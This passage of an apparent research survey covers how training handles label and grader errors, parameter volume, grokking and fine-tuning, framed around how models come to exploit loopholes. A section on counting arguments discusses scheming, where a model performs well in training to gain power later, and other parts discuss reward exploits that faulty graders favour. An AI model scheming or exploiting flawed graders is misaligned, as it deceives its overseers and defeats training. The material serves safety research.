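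When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen the whole dataset once. The student was probably learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising them, because each example was still new when the student reached it. Early stopping is also harder here. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point, as judged by correct labels, recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Using the supervisor's labels to choose the stopping point lost 10 of those points, presumably because those labels contained the same kinds of mistake as the training labels.

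Burns and colleagues then varied the errors while keeping the supervisor's accuracy fixed. Students mostly did not reproduce random errors and were much more accurate than their labels. They improved little on a supervisor that used a subset of their own features, since they could easily reproduce its mistakes. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into each question. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

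Adding a loss term that strengthened the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the size gap between supervisor and student was widest. With the same term, average recovery was under 5% when the question contained the supervisor's answer.

Researchers offer competing explanations of why students don't simply imitate their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes three: the student can represent more than its teacher, its training penalizes complicated solutions more strongly, or training stops before it has absorbed the errors. The third would not protect a student trained for long enough. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyzed small image networks theoretically in *From Linear to Nonlinear* and found that, with plentiful data, the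 student corrects labels early but can get worse with further training, much as Burns's students did.

Later theory also supports the finding that a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its student's. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example with two sets of supervisors that both have an average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending only on whether the supervisors' largest error is of a kind the student can represent. Their exact results cover only linear learners. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that for some regression problems, training on biased labels generally doesn't converge to the right answer, however many labels there are.

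### Noisy rewards

Reinforcement learning can tolerate a surprising amount of random error in the grader. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used GRPO to train a model with eight billion weights on short programming problems. With probability p, they swapped passes and failures in every test result for a group of answers to the same problem.

This changes a reward r to 1 − r and the group average m to 1 − m. The difference r − m becomes −(r − m), so every advantage A simply changes sign. On average, the advantage is

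(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At 20% noise, 60% of the signal remains, and on average it still points the right way. It disappears only at 50%.

Before training, the model's average score on validation problems was 0.487, where 1 means passing every test. Training with a perfect grader raised the score to 0.890. The score was within one percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, but substantially lower at 40%. With only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the true drop at 20% could be nearly three points. The noise did not affect a penalty for badly formatted answers, which may account for part of the improvement.

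Noise that affected answers individually seemed to do more harm than noise that reversed whole groups, probably because it changes which answers in a group look best. At a noise rate of 10%, the model's best score was 0.864 with individual noise and 0.891 with group noise.

These errors had no pattern to learn, and the researchers drew new ones each time a problem came up, so the model couldn't memorise them. Real graders, though, tend to repeat their mistakes. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted their results, a grader with 30 billion weights worked nearly as well as the real tests. With a four-billion-weight grader, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the grader's rewards kept rising. They ran each grader only once, so this evidence is only suggestive.

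One summary of a grader is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls J. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. Because J is an average, like overall accuracy, a grader can have a high J and still accept one kind of wrong answer almost every time.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what developers can observe during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers a grader accepts. In the paper's experiments, separately auditing some answers for correctness made it possible to reduce these errors and increase correct answers at the same time.

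### When literal fitting wins

A model can fit its labels literally by storing individual errors or by learning a rule that predicts them. The conditions for these differ.

| Type of error | Each example seen once | Many passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| Random, but fixed for each example | Mostly averaged out | Memorised, if the network has room |
| Random, and redrawn each time | Slower learning | Slower learning |
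| Patterned | Can become a rule | Can become a more exact rule |

More data makes memorisation harder. Arpit and colleagues found that as the dataset grew, the time needed to fit noisy data increased much faster than the time needed to fit real data. Real examples mostly repeat one another, so each one adds less for the network to store than a random example does. If annotation errors follow a pattern, however, extra examples from the same annotators give the network more evidence of that pattern.

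Spare capacity lets a network memorise errors, but it may also limit the damage they do. On noisy versions of a handwritten-digit task, larger networks did better on new digits than smaller ones. Arpit and colleagues suggest that the extra capacity lets a network memorise the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data. Learning a rule that predicts the annotator's mistakes is more harmful than memorising them individually, because the network will also apply the rule to new cases.

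It is unclear whether larger models will be more or less likely to learn such rules. Burns's larger student models copied fewer mistakes, but their pretraining had not specifically trained them to predict small models. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so human mistakes may be much easier for them to predict.

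## Parameter volume and training as approximate Bayesian sampling

A network with enough weights can fit the same training data by learning a useful rule, using a shortcut or memorising every label. One theory is that training mostly finds the solution that the largest share of possible weight settings produce. If so, the risk from a loophole depends on what share of weight settings produce it and how well it scores, and hardly at all on whether a gradual path leads to it.

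### How weight settings divide among functions

Each setting of a network's weights produces a function, and many settings produce the same one. A function's parameter volume is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce it, usually under the distribution that developers use to initialize the weights.

A tiny network shows how unequal these shares can be. Its input x is 0 or 1, and it outputs "yes" if wx + b is above zero. If w and b are each drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, the network's four possible functions have these volumes:

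| Function | Volume |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 3/8 |
| Always "no" | 3/8 |
| "Yes" only for 0 | 1/8 |
| "Yes" only for 1 | 1/8 |

The output for input 0 depends only on the bias b. The output for input 1 differs only if the weight w has the opposite sign to b and is larger in magnitude, which happens a quarter of the time. Functions that ignore the input therefore take up three quarters of parameter space.

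Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found a much greater imbalance in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies closely followed a formula in which the r-th most common function has a volume of about 1/(89r). If the formula holds for all the functions, the most common has about 1% of the volume and the rarest has about 10³⁹ times less. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion samples can't measure the volume of functions much rarer than one in ten billion.

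The common functions all had short descriptions. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a result from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the function's volume, K(f) is an estimate of the length of its shortest description, and a and b are constants for the network. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a complicated function can't have a large volume, but a simple one may still have a small volume.

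### Weighing volume against fit

The theory compares training to Bayesian sampling, which combines a function's volume with how well it fits the data:

P(f | data) = P(f) × e^(−L(f)) / Z

L(f) is the function's total loss on the training examples. If the loss on each example is −log p, e^(−L(f)) is the probability that the function gives to all the correct labels together. Dividing by Z, the sum of P(f) × e^(−L(f)) over all functions, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The volume P(f) is the prior, and P(f) × e^(−L(f)) / Z is the posterior.

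In the simplest version, a function either fits every training label or is ruled out. Sampling then means drawing random weights until some fit. Suppose the tiny network's only training example labels 0 "yes". Two functions fit that example. "Always yes" has a volume of 3/8 and the other has a volume of 1/8, so the sampler picks "always yes" 75% of the time.

If two functions fit equally well, more data never changes their relative odds. But if a loophole fits even slightly better, its advantage grows with every example. Suppose the intended rule has 1,000 times the loophole's volume, but the loophole's loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example. The odds in favour of the intended rule after N examples are

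1,000 × e^(−0.01N)

| Examples | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for the intended rule |
| 500 | 7 to 1 for the intended rule |
| 691 | Even |
| 1,000 | 22 to 1 for the loophole |
| 2,000 | 485,000 to 1 for the loophole |

The two are equally probable when 0.01N equals the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. Only the logarithm of the volume ratio matters, so even a ratio of 10¹⁰⁰ would raise the number of examples needed to only about 23,000. The annotator who labelled cats on leads as dogs gave the loophole an advantage of 0.20 nats per example, which would cancel a thousandfold difference in volume after 35 examples.

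### How closely SGD matches the posterior

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested how closely real training resembles this sampler. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The researchers identified each trained network by its answers to 100 test images, since nobody could list its answers to every possible image. This gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions that fit the training data.

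To measure how often SGD finds each function, the researchers trained the network a million times from different random weights. Drawing random weights until a network fitted 10,000 labels would have taken far too long, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process. This method relies on the outputs of an infinitely wide random network, which follow a joint bell curve on any set of images. The researchers could use that curve to calculate which test answers were likely given the training labels, and draw a million sets of answers without drawing any weights.

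The two sets of frequencies agreed closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two estimates of each function's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten. On average, SGD got 1.88% of test images wrong and the sampler 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other kinds of network, with film reviews and pictures of clothes, and with several variants of SGD.

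This agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. The researchers found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a hundred numbers, one for each image's difficulty, predict most of the functions' probabilities. The digits that were hard for SGD were therefore largely the same ones that were hard for the sampler. The test also treats two networks as the same if they give the same answers on 100 ordinary digits, so it could miss a loophole that affects only unusual inputs.

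Mingard and colleagues describe the posterior as the main influence on what SGD finds, but accept that there are others. With one variant of SGD, for example, the average error was 1.13% when each step used 32 images and 2.67% when it used 512. Volume can't explain the difference, because the network and data were the same. Increasing the step size for the 512-image batches reduced the error to 2.14%.

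The match was much worse when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. Trained networks then got 13.4% of the test images wrong, compared with 5.8% for the sampler. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the sampler's probability but only 24.3% of the trained networks'. Training still found nearly all the high-volume functions, but most runs ended at others. The researchers attribute this to noisy labels making the differences in volume less extreme, which leaves more room for other influences. This is a problem for using the theory to predict loopholes, because wrong labels are a common source of them.

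### Random weights that fit the data

A more direct test is to draw random weights until they fit the data, then try the resulting networks on new examples. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that these random networks did about as well as trained ones on very simple tasks. Peleg and Hein found that the random networks did worse in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). The method works only with tiny datasets, because a random function matches 32 yes-or-no labels about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

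In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, since Yang and colleagues had found support for the volume theory with larger datasets. They studied networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, using an algorithm from physics that takes a random walk through the possible weight settings, changing a few weights at a time. Whenever the walk reaches a combination of training and test accuracy, the algorithm makes future visits to that combination less likely. Once the walk visits all the combinations about equally often, the size of these adjustments shows how many weight settings produce each one.

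The table shows accuracy on new handwritten digits for the smallest network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among weight settings that fit the training images perfectly, and "full gradient" means each training step used all the training images.

| Training images | Random | Full gradient | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

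Training's advantage over random weights generally shrank with more data across three network designs and two datasets, but it was still between 5 and 14 percentage points at 600 images. Whether the gap is closing also depends on the measure. In the table, random weights made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, they made 1.6 times as many errors with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600.

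Random weights probably generalise as well as they do because a simple rule can fit inside a large network in a huge number of ways. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this for weights drawn evenly from all the settings that fit the data. Suppose a small network with w neurons per layer and d layers computes the rule behind the labels, and the network being trained has W neurons per layer and D layers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most about

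wdWD / n

where n is the number of examples. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the top of the fraction is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. The small network can sit inside the large one while most of the spare weights vary.

The "rule behind the labels" in this theorem needn't be the one the designers wanted. If a grader follows a simple but faulty rule, the theorem favours that rule. Madhow and Wang also cover scattered wrong labels, but when a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, their limit becomes roughly Wε, where W is the number of neurons per layer. With 1,000 neurons per layer and 1% wrong labels, the limit is about 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

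Whether the volume explanation holds may also depend on a network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of learning, and proves that in this model the explanation fails when the network is wide relative to its depth and holds when it is deep relative to its width.

### Estimating the volume of a trained network

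In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume of the region around a trained network's weights in which the network behaves almost the same. They move the weights in a random direction until the network's predictions change by a set amount, usually 0.01 nats on average, and record the distance. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the volume.

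Volume is hard to estimate from random directions because it depends on distance raised to the power of the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, a direction that is 10% longer counts for 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, times as much. A few long directions can therefore account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling.

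By their estimate, the chance of drawing the small language model Pythia 31M at random is one in 10^360,000,000. This figure is of little use for studying loopholes, because the posterior depends only on the relative volumes of competing solutions. A comparison of two image networks is more useful. Both fitted their training data, but the researchers had also trained one to do badly on a separate set of images. That network generalised worse and had a smaller volume, as the theory predicts.

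Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They also think the strict claim that training samples from the posterior is probably false, and they prefer weaker versions. In one version, training ends up in each basin with probability proportional to its volume but doesn't sample fairly within the basin.

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for Bayesian models, studies how volume shrinks near a minimum. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the minimum. For small c,

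V(c) ≈ c^λ

The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient. It is half the number of weights if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and lower if some directions are flat. With c = 0.01, a region has a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰ if λ is 5 and 10⁻²⁰ if λ is 10. A lower λ therefore means more weight settings do almost equally well.

Combining this formula with the fit term gives a region's approximate weight in the posterior after n examples:

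e^(−nℓ) × n^(−λ)

Here ℓ is the region's lowest average loss per example. Suppose a loophole's λ is higher than the intended solution's by 10, but its loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example. Ignoring constants, the loophole overtakes the intended solution after about 9,100 examples. The volume penalty grows only with the logarithm of n, so a steady advantage in fit eventually outweighs it.

### Counting arguments for scheming

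Volume is also at issue in a dispute about scheming, in which a model performs well in training in order to gain power later. If an honest model and a schemer score equally well, training data can't separate them, and on the sampling view their volumes decide. Carlsmith has set out a counting argument for expecting schemers:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
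2. A schemer can earn high reward with a very wide range of long-term goals, because doing well in training helps it pursue any of them.
3. In that sense, more of the possible high-reward models are schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, training should be expected to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalise. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. It generalised to new sums, even though nearly every function that fits those examples gets most of the 100 million possible pairs wrong. Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%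 or less.

The addition example does show that counting every function equally is a mistake, as expected given the enormous differences in their parameter volume. Defenders of counting reply that one should count algorithms, or the weight settings that implement them, instead of functions. A simple algorithm then counts for more because it leaves more of the network free to vary. Networks that generalise can then outnumber those that don't, so the success of ordinary training no longer refutes counting.

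This reply answers the objection to counting but doesn't show that schemers outnumber honest models. Suppose 20 bits describe a whole model, and an honest model needs 10 of them set in a particular way. The other 10 can vary, so there are 1,024 versions of the honest model. Suppose there are also 100 possible schemers, each with a different goal and each needing 15 particular bits. Each has 32 versions, for a total of 3,200, so schemers outnumber honest models by about three to one. But if planning a deception takes five more bits, each schemer has only one version, and honest models outnumber schemers by about ten to one. Which kind is more numerous depends on how many bits each needs, and neither side has measured this.

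Carlsmith roughly estimates part of the difference. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, picking out a typical one takes at most about 50 bits. Giving a schemer the simplest goal might therefore save about 50 weights, a tiny fraction of a trillion-weight model, and he concludes that the advantage is probably very small. However, if each saved bit doubles the volume, 50 bits multiply it by about 10¹⁵, which is a large advantage when both models score equally well. The extra reasoning that scheming requires could easily take more than 50 bits, and Carlsmith notes that it might need additional weights.

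Other arguments for scheming don't rest on counting finished models. The "nearest max-reward goal" argument discussed earlier, for example, is about which change to a model's current goal SGD can make most easily. Carlsmith doubts that we can predict what training will produce without considering the path it takes. He points out that if we could, and if training strongly favoured simple goals, it might produce a model that wants to maximise hydrogen even though its training was all about gold coins.

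### What the sampling view implies for loopholes

Bayesian sampling could give a different result from gradient descent in the one-weight network described earlier. There, a hump in the loss keeps gradient descent at the intended solution, w = 1, although the loss is 0.10 lower at the loophole, w = 6. The hump does not affect the posterior odds between the two solutions. If the two low-loss regions have equal volumes and the losses are averages per example, a sampler would be about 1,000 times as likely to land at the loophole as at the intended solution after 69 examples.

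Distance matters only through the starting distribution. Suppose the starting weight follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Weights near the loophole at 6 are about 40 million times less likely than weights near 1, but the loophole's better fit offsets this difference after 175 examples. If the loophole were at 600, offsetting the difference would take about 1.8 million examples.

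If large networks behaved like this, keeping a model's starting behaviour far from a loophole would give little lasting protection. Correcting the labels or rewards that give the loophole its better score would matter much more. Different runs would also tend to find the same solutions, which is called low path dependence.

Gradient descent with suitable added noise eventually samples from the posterior, but Scherlis and Belrose note that this would take unrealistically long. In a realistic run, a barrier can prevent the network from reaching a solution with a high posterior probability.

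None of these studies tests the sampling view on a large language model. Pythia 31M is tiny by current standards, and Scherlis and Belrose estimated its volume without training it repeatedly to see how often the same behaviour results. The studies don't test reinforcement learning either. The posterior assumes that all functions are compared on the same data, which fails in reinforcement learning because the model's behaviour determines what data it gets.

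Belrose and Pope point out that reinforcement learning can itself resemble Bayesian updating when it includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The prior is then the starting model's probability of giving each answer, rather than a volume of weights. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / β)

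where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model produces an exploit once in a million answers, and the exploit earns 1 more than any other answer. With β = 0.05, the reward multiplies its odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the ideal policy uses the exploit more than 99% of the time. But a real run may never sample the exploit, and so may never move towards that policy.

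## Grokking and other late changes in training

If training resembled Bayesian sampling, a network that had settled on one solution could later move to a better one. Something like this happens in grokking, when a small network starts answering unseen questions correctly long after memorising its training data. Some people conclude that gradient descent will eventually find the best solution, however remote.

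### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on modular arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round to zero at a fixed modulus, like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 97, 90 + 20 gives 13 instead of 110. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 13 comes after 12. The researchers trained them on some of the possible equations and tested them on the rest.

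The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" used division modulo 97 and trained on half of the roughly 9,300 possible equations. Accuracy on the training equations was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the others barely improved for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. With plenty of equations, accuracy on the training and held-out equations rose together. On a related task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the equations, removing one percentage point of the data increased the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by between five and eight. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised within the available steps, even when it trained on 95% of the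 equations.

### The algorithm that replaces memorisation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out from a network's weights how it added numbers with a modulus of 113. The network had learned to place numbers around a circle and add them by rotation:

1. It turns the inputs a and b into the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
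2. It combines the two angles using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five frequencies and adds up the results.

Adding 113 to a number moves it around the circle by a whole number of turns, so sums wrap automatically. Using several frequencies separates the right answer from wrong answers that would otherwise score almost as high. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the correct one scores 1. If all five of the network's frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) count equally, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

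Knowing the frequencies let the researchers measure the two solutions separately at earlier points in training. They kept only the five frequencies in the network's outputs to see how well the circle method worked alone. They also removed only those frequencies to see how much of the network's success on the training sums came from memorisation.

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen sums |
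|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the sums and makes no use of the five frequencies | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circle method gradually takes over the training sums | Low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Jumps to nearly 100% |

The network had therefore learned most of the useful algorithm well before accuracy jumped, much like the invisible progress on parity. Accuracy on new sums presumably stayed low because the memorising part of the network still produced wrong answers.

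This success helps little in spotting a loophole in advance. Nanda and colleagues could look for the circle method in earlier versions of the network only because they had already decoded the final one, and they could not predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

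### Why training drops a solution that already works

Once a network has memorised its data, the loss is close to zero, so fit alone gives it little reason to change. Developers often add weight decay, however, which steadily shrinks the weights. One way to write the full objective is

total loss = loss on the data + (α/2) × sum of squared weights

where α sets the strength of the decay. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the effect with a network that has only two weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, which any weights that add up to 2 will fit. Training first arrives near w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, which would give 10 as the answer to 3 + 5. Weight decay then slides the weights to 1 and 1, which add any two numbers correctly. The data loss stays almost zero throughout, while the sum of squared weights falls from 4 to 2.

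In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to parts of a larger network, which they call circuits. A circuit is more efficient if it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. In their account, grokking occurs when a general circuit is more efficient than a memorising one but slower to learn. The memorising circuit fits the data first, and training then lowers the total loss by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one. In a simplified simulation, the general circuit never took over if the researchers made it less efficient.

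The amount of data matters because the memorising circuit must store each new example, whereas the general circuit already handles it. Varma and colleagues confirmed that memorising circuits needed larger weights as the dataset grew and that general ones did not. Memorising should therefore be the more efficient solution below some critical dataset size.

They used this to predict a reversal, which they call ungrokking. They trained a network until it answered every unseen sum correctly, then continued training it on only a small part of the same data. When that part was below the critical size, the network went back to memorising, and its accuracy on unseen sums dropped to nearly zero. As predicted, the strength of weight decay made no difference to the final accuracy. They also expected that a network trained on close to the critical amount of data might end up with a mixture of the two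 circuits. At least six of 200 runs clearly showed this mixture, with middling accuracy on unseen sums.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation for grokking, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues didn't use any. But the networks Nanda and colleagues studied never grokked without it or some similar pressure. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does.

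Later papers differ on how weight size matters. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks with the same weight decay grokked at almost exactly the same overall weight size across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok varied sevenfold. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, the size of each step relative to the weights. The accounts overlap, since shrinking the weights makes each step relatively larger. But a higher learning rate could also produce grokking when the weights did not shrink.

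### Late transitions in language models

Evidence for grokking in language models is much weaker. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking rarely matters in practice. They note that the clearest cases use small artificial datasets, and that researchers have had to start networks with unusually large weights to produce grokking on other kinds of data. They add that attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed.

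Language models acquire some abilities abruptly, but often early in training. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 models. All the models with more than one layer suddenly became better at using earlier text to predict later text, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracked whether Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, preferred grammatical sentences. Its accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and the last version studied had been trained on 286 billion. These changes were fast, but there is no sign that the models first fitted their data in another way.

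In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a model with seven billion weights. They reported "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts levelled off well before accuracy jumped on a related group of test questions. They found no general switch from memorising to generalising.

Part of this pattern comes from grouping the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which almost guaranteed a jump at about that time. The grouping did not guarantee the delay, but with ten versions its timing is only approximate. "Memorised" also has a weaker meaning here than in the arithmetic experiments, because the model saw most texts only about once, and its loss on a text could level off before it had seen that text at all.

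Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, point out that Li and colleagues also fine-tuned each version before testing it, so it is unclear how much of the change came from pretraining. Muckatira and colleagues used smaller models, with 35 to 130 million weights. They compared grammar questions whose key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text with questions whose phrase had not. In the main model, accuracy usually reached 80% on the first kind 100 to 900 steps before it did on the second.

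This is a better-controlled comparison, because random divisions of the same questions did not produce similar delays. But the researchers selected the five types of grammar question from a set of 67, after excluding those that the models learned too early or not at all and one that showed no delay. The training loss also fell throughout. The models learned familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones, which doesn't show that they abandoned a finished solution.

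Some claims rest on even less evidence. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) infer a transition from changes in the words that a 3.6-million-weight model produced while learning to imitate Shakespeare one character at a time. The transition came early in training, so it is little evidence about late changes.

### Whether training reaches distant optima

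Some people who worry about advanced AI argue from grokking that the gradient points from the start towards memorisation and also, more weakly, towards the distant general solution. Training may therefore reach better solutions whatever it learns along the way. If so, an AI's acceptable goals partway through training would offer little reassurance, because further training could replace it with a more capable system that had different goals. Proponents acknowledge that it is unclear how general the effect is.

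Grokking shows that a network may not keep the first solution that fits its data, but gradient descent doesn't need to detect a remote optimum to make the switch. In the two-weight example, every small move from (0, 2) towards (1, 1) lowers the total loss, so a gradual path connects the two solutions. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a similar gradual change in a larger network. Weight decay moved the network between solutions that both fitted the data, taking about 100,000 times as long as the original fit. This kind of movement would not take a network over a barrier, or across a region as flat as the ones in the parity problem.

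There is also little sign of the general solution at the start of training. Nanda and colleagues found that their network made no use of the five important frequencies for the first 1,400 passes through the data. Training may have been pushing the network weakly toward the general solution during that time, but their measures didn't detect it.

The outcome also depends on how training proceeds. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition with various rules for turning errors into weight changes. All the networks fitted the training sums, but with some rules they never generalised. The rules that led to grokking all produced the circle method, which gives the argument some support, but the number of neurons involved varied. In one layer of 256 neurons, the method used the equivalent of about 154 under a standard rule and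 about 254 when the researchers equalised the size of the learning signal across neurons.

Long training doesn't always make a model switch from memorizing to generalizing. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer with 10.6 million weights got about 98% of familiar kinds of sums right but none of 40 held-out sums after 1.5 million training steps.

Further training can also make a network worse. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) reports that networks trained without weight decay grokked, then lost much of their accuracy on unseen examples after about ten million steps of training on the same data. A follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), found that weight decay reduced this drop in one of the two kinds of network it tested.

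### When the same pressure favours a loophole

In modular arithmetic, the compact rule that fits the data is also the intended one, so weight decay happens to help. But if the designers of the two-weight network had wanted it to double its second input, the first solution, (0, 2), would have been correct, and weight decay would have replaced it with an unwanted rule. Both rules fit the single training example equally well, so the loss on the data would not reveal the change.

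In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a simple network with large initial weights and weak weight decay. Early in training, the network tends to rely on many inputs, and later on only a few. When the true rule used three inputs, the network grokked. When the true rule depended on many inputs, the network at first classified both training and new examples perfectly, but then its accuracy on new examples suddenly dropped, a reversal they called "misgrokking".

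They also proved that, for a broad class of networks, the switch comes at a time of about

ln(s) / λ

where s is the scale of the starting weights and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Halving the decay doubles the wait, as does increasing the starting scale from 10 to 100. The proof assumes large starting weights, so it doesn't predict when a pretrained language model would switch.

If a loophole and the intended solution fit the data equally well, weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights. If one fits better, the formula for total loss shows how much larger its weights can be before the penalty outweighs the better fit. With α = 0.0001, a loophole that lowers the loss on the data by 0.01 lowers the total loss only if it adds less than 200 to the sum of squared weights. A loophole that fits the data better and needs smaller weights is favoured on both counts.

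An exploit that replaces many separate honest methods could have this second advantage. Adding more kinds of task with the same faulty grader would then strengthen the pressure towards the exploit, as adding sums did for the circle method. Nobody has shown this in a large model, and honest methods also share many skills, which would reduce the exploit's advantage.

In reinforcement learning, weight decay does not make a model sample an exploit in the first place, and plateaus and sudden takeovers by an exploit can occur without any pressure towards smaller weights.

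## How far fine-tuning moves a pretrained model

The grokking experiments started from random weights, whereas reinforcement learning on a language model starts from pretrained ones. Reinforcement learning changes the model very little by several measures, but it may still be able to take the model to a remote loophole.

### Four measures of change

Researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning in four main ways:

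- Relative distance is the size of the change divided by the size of the original weights, ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If every weight changes by 1% of its value, the distance is 0.01.
- The share of weights changed is the fraction that differ by more than some threshold.
- The rank of a change is the number of independent directions it takes to describe it.
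- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares outputs instead of weights. It measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers.

Suppose one layer of a network is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights. A rank-one change to this matrix is a column of 4,096 numbers multiplied by a row of 4,096 numbers. Those 8,192 numbers are only 0.05% as many as the matrix contains, but the change can alter every weight. Changing only the 4,096 weights on the diagonal alters 0.02% of the weights, but that change has the highest possible rank. Neither a change's rank nor the number of weights it alters limits how far the weights move, because making the change a hundred times larger leaves both the same.

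### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

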